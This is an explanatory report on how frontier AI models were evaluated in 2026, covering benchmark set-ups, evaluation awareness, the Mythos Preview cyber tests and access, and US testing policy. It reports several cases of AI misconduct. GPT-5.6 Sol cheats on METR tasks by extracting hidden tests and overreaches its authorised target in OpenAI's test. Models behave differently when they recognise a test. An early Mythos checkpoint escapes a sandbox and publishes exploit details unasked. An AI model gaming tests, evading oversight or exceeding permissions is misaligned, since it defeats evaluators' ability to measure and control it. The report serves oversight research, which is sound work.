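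The method still requires realistic tests because it assumes that the test queries come from the same range as the later ones. The experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. The forecast also depends on ten data points, so a different test set could change it. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probabilities directly from the model, which an outside evaluator with black-box access may be unable to do. Such an evaluator could estimate them by asking the same question many times, but this is expensive.

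### How much effort testers put into the model

Elicitation is what testers do to get the best performance out of a model. AISI lists methods such as rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further in the subject of the test, and building software that lets it use tools. In its first year, the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated user could achieve.

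In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisation published both results on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. People can solve all of the games.

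ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model in two set-ups, each at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The "provider adapter" set-up used features OpenAI had designed for the model. These kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the earlier parts of a long conversation so that the model could keep using them.

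| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard set-up | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

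The model did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. A tester who didn't know which features to turn on could therefore have doubled the money or computing power spent on the standard set-up and still missed the result.

Both scores are valid for their own purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to see how well a model works with its developer's tools. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker will use whatever tools help. It is a mistake to compare a score from one set-up with a score from the other, but news coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own launch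 report had made this comparison.

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled its researchers, given what the model could do elsewhere. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with similar features support its explanation. An outside evaluator testing an unreleased model without knowing about these settings could easily have reported the low score as the model's limit.

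#### Budget and repeated attempts

GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics show how budget and chance can affect a test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. It had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

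In the benchmark run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different software around the model. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 5 problems across all attempts. The full set of attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The model solved two of these problems on every attempt, one six times out of six and the other four out of four. It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two in one of three. If a model solves a problem a third of the time, a single attempt will miss that ability two times out of three. Epoch AI also made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 other problems, and all of them failed. By the formula above, five failures on one problem are compatible with a success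 rate of up to 45%, and two failures with up to 78%, so these attempts are weak evidence that the model could not have solved any of those 56 problems.

The main run also had a fault that came from testing an unreleased product. OpenAI had not published the model's price, so Epoch AI calculated the spending at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the actual price. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the unsuccessful attempts had really cost $545 to $572 each. The model had solved a third problem for $405, but Epoch AI removed it from the score because that exceeded the limit. The score fell from 3 to 2, although the model's ability had not changed. Adamczewski and Bloom concluded that spending more finds more solutions, but they had not yet measured how quickly the number rises.

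The test's format also lowers the score, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean. An AI-generated proof of one earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A test result can therefore go out of date quickly, but the 17 solutions don't show that GPT-6 Astra could have solved those problems.

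Outsiders sometimes find an ability first. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in another Epoch AI collection of open mathematical questions. Epoch AI then repeated their approach in its own software. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve the problem at least some of the time. Outsiders can also be the first to find a dangerous ability after release, when many more people are experimenting with the model than any test team could employ.

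### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model might also act recklessly because it has worked out that the situation is simulated and nobody will suffer. It might deliberately underperform in tests of ability.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers, two of whom work at UK AISI, assembled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one was a test. The researchers combined the answers into a score and checked how well it separated the tests from real use. On their measure, guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would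 give 1.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.89, which means that when given one test record and one non-test record, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Even these measurements depended on the method. A set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability. The models also tended to rate records written by Claude models as closer to real use, whichever model was judging. Which model wrote the record accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, so the researchers corrected for this. A more important limitation is that they asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, which doesn't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or whether it acts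 on the answer.

Other researchers have searched models' written reasoning for unprompted signs that they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 Apollo Research measurement that found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of a goal its users don't share. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the share of cases with such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts probably miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

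Experimental evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research altered how much models reasoned about their situation, then watched for covert behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. The experiment doesn't measure how much worse a given model will behave in public use, which depends on the model and the task.

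If a model behaves unusually well whenever it recognises a test, running more tests that it recognises will not correct the error. Even 10,000 of them would produce a precise but misleading result. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour during tests, but the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

### Cheating and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

If a model cheats on a test, its score may not be a minimum, because an apparent success may not show the ability that testers meant to measure. METR encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes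 and a day.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating (METR, 2026).

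| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

No scoring rule fully solves the problem of cheating. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low. Scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the middle estimate, which leaves them out, has a very wide range. By METR's usual method, the model's time horizon was roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. If cheating counted as success, it was nearly seven working weeks.

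METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it depended partly on the developer's own evidence because METR's test was inconclusive.

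METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had noticed the cheating, since this suggested they would also notice more serious problems. But if a later model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection instead of learning to behave better. According to METR, a conventional test before release could not tell which had happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

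### What testers said in July 2026

In July 2026, several testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some of them were getting days with a new model where they had once had weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other test teams, and the developer limited the number of requests, so they could reach the limit long before finishing a thorough evaluation.

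A short testing window matters more as tests get longer. A typical successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. A tester running one attempt at a time, around the clock, would need nearly eight days for 12 such runs, plus time for any mistakes or changes of method. The tester could finish only seven in five days.

Good tests have also become expensive to build. Many frontier models now score highly on routine hacking tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. Amin Karbasi of Cisco called this "a crisis in benchmarking" and warned that uniformly high scores might mean companies had trained their models on the test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said information about each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, in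 a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. When he raised this, one frontier company replied that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would mean searching for weaknesses in other people's systems.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of these difficulties arise because the tests are voluntary. Companies choose whether to give access, so "you have to stay on their good side", he said. An evaluator may therefore hesitate to demand another week or a higher request limit, though Chan's account does not show that any evaluator has softened its findings.

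METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much control a developer can have over what an evaluator publishes. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight the public could rely on.

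### What more time would solve

Extra time helps most with elicitation. Testers can find out why a model is failing, repair their software and run the task again. Charnock and colleagues also expect longer testing windows to let evaluators design tests for a particular model and to reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. UK AISI returned to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, for repeated tests in April and May 2026. With more time, METR might have rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on, although a capable model could find new loopholes.

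A longer test would help find rare behaviour, but only to a limited extent. Moving from 5 business days to 20 would allow four times as many sessions at the same rate. In the earlier example, running 4,000 sessions instead of 1,000 would raise the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions from 9.5% to 33%. A higher request limit would do the same without delaying the release. Neither change would produce nearly as many sessions as public use, so somebody has to keep watching for failures after release.

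More time does little about evaluation awareness unless testers use it to make their tests more realistic or to study the model's internal workings, which may require deeper access. It also can't make an easy test informative about a much stronger model, or let testers predict changes the developer will make after release. An evaluator with 20 days still depends on the company's consent. Longer testing also burdens the developer, which needs staff to supervise the evaluation and may have to postpone a release.

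Some testers want outside evaluation to start during training. METR argued in 2025 that a model can do harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, made the same point in Axios a week after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Earlier tests would still sample only some of a model's behaviour, and the model could still recognise that it was being tested.

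### Whether developers' own testing fills the gap

A developer could reply that the short outside test is only a final check. Its own staff have worked with the model for months, can run it as often as they can afford, and know which settings produce its best performance. OpenAI's correction of the ARC-AGI-3 scores supports this argument, as does METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had extensively monitored that model's use inside the company and found relevant incidents, and an outside team with a week of access could not have collected that evidence.

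Even a long test can miss behaviour it wasn't designed to check for. After the Hugging Face break-in showed the need, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in the public product. Ten runs of this test would almost certainly have revealed behaviour that common, but OpenAI did not have the test before the break-in.

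GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target in 0% of cases, a considerable improvement on that test. The number of runs and whether they resemble real work determine how low the true rate must be. OpenAI designed the test around one known incident, so the result gives less assurance about kinds of overreach that nobody has seen yet.

When Anthropic evaluated OpenAI's models in 2025, it wrote that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. Outside testers bring different ideas and have less reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but they lack the developer's time and records. When OpenAI gave METR information about incidents inside the company, METR could draw on months of internal use without months of access, though it could assess only the incidents that OpenAI had found and chosen to share.

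## Claude Mythos Preview and selective access (April and May 2026)

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

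The partners at launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

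Anthropic restricted access to the model because someone who wants to repair a program and someone who wants to break into it can make the same request, and the company had no filters precise enough to serve one and stop the other. It monitored the partners' requests but did not block them, so its choice of users was the main protection against misuse. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction.

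Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour because it might damage internal systems. It had not done this for any earlier model.

### What Anthropic claimed and what outsiders could check

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

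The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, and the model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a flaw. Copies of the model then took one file each, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and wrote up what they found. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. When another computer confirmed which range of data it had received, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so far out of bounds that the arithmetic overflowed, and the system would delete the only entry in a list and try to write to it. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but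 nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

OpenBSD's developers have repaired that flaw, so any specialist can check the account. In April, more than 99% of the others were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of these, Carlini and colleagues published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the hash until then, and it doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

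In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Flaws in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
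| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, known to be repaired | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They found that 90.6% of the flaws were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two samples may contain different mixes of flaws, but the larger one suggests that the model's severity ratings are too high more often than the April figure implied. Anthropic's headline number, more than 10,000 severe flaws, came mostly from partners searching their own software, and outsiders could not check it.

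Claims about exploits were easier to test. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, so the total overstates how many different ways the model had to attack Firefox users.

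Results on two academic benchmarks were similar. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code on 21 of 41 targets in ExploitBench, a set of repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. No other model did this on any target with the same software. On ExploitGym, with the targets' security protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these trials itself but gave the ExploitBench transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

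Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Newly recorded severe flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

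*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, takes the opposite view and describes finding unknown flaws as the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI's reading is better supported, because it separates what the model can do from how much money people spent using it.

### UK AISI's 32-step network attack

UK AISI ran the best-known independent test, having received an early version of the model before the announcement. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which the attacker already has a foothold and must steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours.

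The model used standard agent software with a common set of hacking tools. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the software condensed earlier work so that long attempts could continue.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is only weak evidence of how it would handle the industrial part.

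UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The score could also be too low, because the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

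In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published on 13 May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview.

#### Whether 6 out of 10 is better than 3 out of 10

The success rate doubled, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance. The two versions had 9 successes between them in 20 attempts. Those successes could be distributed among the attempts in 167,960 ways, all equally likely if the versions were equally good. In 105,840 of them, one version gets 4 successes and the other gets 5. The remaining 62,120 give a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6, so the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37.

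Two equally capable versions would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to establish an improvement over 3 out of 10 by the usual 5% standard, since 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. With 30 attempts each, rates of 30% and 60% would have just met that standard, with a p-value of about 0.04.

Other evidence suggests that the newer version is better. It completed a simulation that the earlier version had failed, and UK AISI reported stronger cyber results from it overall. Epoch AI found that the early version was close to GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks, while the version that partners received was much better at writing exploits.

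#### What a new checkpoint does to an old result

UK AISI tested an earlier version than the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April, so its April results did not directly measure what partners could do. In the system card, Anthropic's own results came from the final version unless otherwise stated, but the outside hacking tests used an early snapshot.

Successes in testing usually carry over to later versions better than failures do. If an early checkpoint can take over a network, a later one probably can too, unless training has made it more likely to refuse. A failure can go out of date in weeks, as it did with Cooling Tower. UK AISI warned that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) took this to mean that Mythos was "improving on its own", but the institute had tested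 a newer version.

Further training can also correct bad behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic said all the severe incidents of this kind involved versions that predated some of its most effective training. A test of an early checkpoint can therefore understate what the released model can do and overstate how often it misbehaves. Testers have to repeat the important tests on the version people will use to find out whether the earlier results still hold.

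### Who had access, and when

The dates below refer to Mythos Preview unless the table names a later model.

| Group | Access |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | Early version from 24 February |
| UK AISI | Early version before 7 April; newer checkpoint by 13 May |
| METR and Epoch AI | Before 7 April |
| Launch partners | By 7 April, many of them several weeks earlier |
| More than 40 other organisations | By 7 April |
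| NSA | By 19 April, according to unnamed sources |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it by 21 April |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | June, according to unnamed sources |
| About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | From June, once they met security requirements |
| ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency | Offer around 1 June; testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |

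US agencies did not get access to the model in order of their responsibility for defence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps to protect banks, power plants and other essential services, still had no access on 21 April. Anthropic had only briefed it on what the model could do. The NSA was reportedly using the model even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Reuters could not immediately verify the NSA's use, according to techpartner.news' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

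In April, the Treasury was still negotiating for access to Claude Mythos Preview. When CISA finally got the model, the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

European officials waited longer for access. The Parliament Magazine reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the European Commission had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access without success, while OpenAI had agreed to share GPT-5.5-Cyber with the Commission's AI Office. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access if needed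 once its enforcement powers began in August.

Around the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, a source said in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. By 1 July the offer had not led to access, following a US export ban on Mythos 5, the model's successor. The Commission confirmed this in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

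ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the April announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

Much less is public about other governments and banks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the 150 organisations added in June as mostly providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare, but names none of them. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Anthropic's May update mentions other partner banks without naming them, and says the model helped one of them stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

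Independent researchers needed an invitation from Anthropic to use the model. Some outside groups tested a pre-release version, and open-source maintainers could apply for access. Researchers without an invitation could examine only the repaired flaws and the published scores.

### The arguments over selective access

Anthropic's main argument was that defenders needed a head start. Attackers can't exploit a flaw on machines where it has already been fixed. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A LessWrong commentator argued in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have meant "chaos".

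Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone who installs the new version benefits, including people in countries whose governments never got access. This is the best answer to the complaint that Anthropic protected only its partners.

But the head start helps only to the extent that flaws are repaired. By 22 May maintainers had repaired about 14% of the severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many had received the reports only recently, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. Still, a severe flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Repairs to Firefox or OpenBSD also did not fix flaws in software that organisations had written themselves, and organisations that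 weren't partners could not use the model to search their own code.

Anthropic chose those partners. It acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had chosen about 200. The first were mainly US companies. A critic in The Parliament Magazine warned that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the choice, since partners that used up their free credits would pay for the model.

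The same control affected what outsiders could verify, because most of the evidence for the model's abilities came from Anthropic or from organisations it had selected. UK AISI's results are valuable partly because the institute published them itself, including the failures, but its access also depended on Anthropic. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) points out that findings from the institute's earlier tests had led Anthropic to change its defences. By withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute, Anthropic lost the chance to use such findings to correct its safeguards before launch.

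Restricting the model was reasonable, given how far ahead it was at writing exploits and how weak the available safeguards were. Leaving one company to choose every recipient is harder to justify. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over the work.

### The CAISI agreements of 5 May 2026

On 5 May, while CISA was still waiting for Mythos Preview, another US government body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST said that these built on "previously announced partnerships", which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the government's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but the description fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed agreements in August 2024.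 The announcement did not include the renegotiated terms, so outsiders can't tell how they changed.

NIST said developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This went beyond what the 2024 agreements had publicly promised, but NIST did not say developers were required to do it. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, which may prevent officials from publishing what they find. NIST said the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements" and, as in 2024, did not announce any power to delay a release.

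CAISI's total of more than 40 counts completed evaluations, though some accounts mistake it for the number of published reports. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations were public. If the total goes back to 2024, it includes at least two public ones, the joint reports with UK AISI on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. CAISI stopped publishing reports later in 2026.

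## US government testing becomes less public (June to September 2026)

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced its new testing agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in deciding which AI models the government should see early. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Testing remained voluntary for companies, but outsiders could find out less about the tests and the rules behind them.

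### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days to build a system for examining powerful models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would lead the work, according to the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, but the order does not mention CAISI itself.

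The agencies had to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this decision after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who runs the White House's cyber office. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see the results for its own model.

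The order's wording has the NSA director set the threshold but doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. The director probably does that too, since no other official has a comparable role. A company would find it hard to contest the decision unless its staff had clearance to see the tests.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, which lets a developer do the following:

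1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
3. Choose those partners together with the government, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

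The 30 days come before partners receive the model. The order does not limit how long partners may have it before public release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the 30 days as coming before a model's "wider release", which leaves out the partner stage.

Under this sequence, officials would have received Claude Mythos Preview before any of Anthropic's partners. If a full 30-day review had begun on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started using the model, it would have lasted until 26 March, and some partners would probably have started looking for flaws later than they did.

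Thirty days is also a maximum, so a two-day review would comply with the order. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as the minimum an outside evaluator should have, and a full 30-day review would just meet that standard.

The joint choice of partners addresses part of the complaint about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic alone decided who received the model. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners and no way for a rejected organisation to appeal. The order also directed CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain. CISA had 30 days to do this, although the agencies had 60 days to define "covered model".

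Hacking ability alone determines which models are reviewed under the order. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The US institute tested both abilities in 2024, and CAISI can still test both under its own agreements with developers.

#### The clause against licensing

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse a review without breaking the order. If the developer agrees to a review, the order gives officials no power to stop a release because of what they find.

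But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. The government has other powers, and in June it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, suggested that members consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order. A company that knows the government can block its product has a strong reason to accept an officially voluntary review. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) went further, calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

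The 30-day limit also gives developers little protection because the order, like most executive orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials asked for more time, a developer could refuse but could not sue them under the order.

### The government's calendar and the companies'

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before partners received it. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to an analysis by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. BGR found only one other notable change, which gave the commerce secretary a formal role in the consultations.

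Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed version "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought it was otherwise practically unchanged, and that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

Companies did not wait for the agencies to finish the framework.

| Date in 2026 | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
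| 2 June | Trump signs the order | |
| 9 June | Press reports that officials have halted CAISI's publications | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
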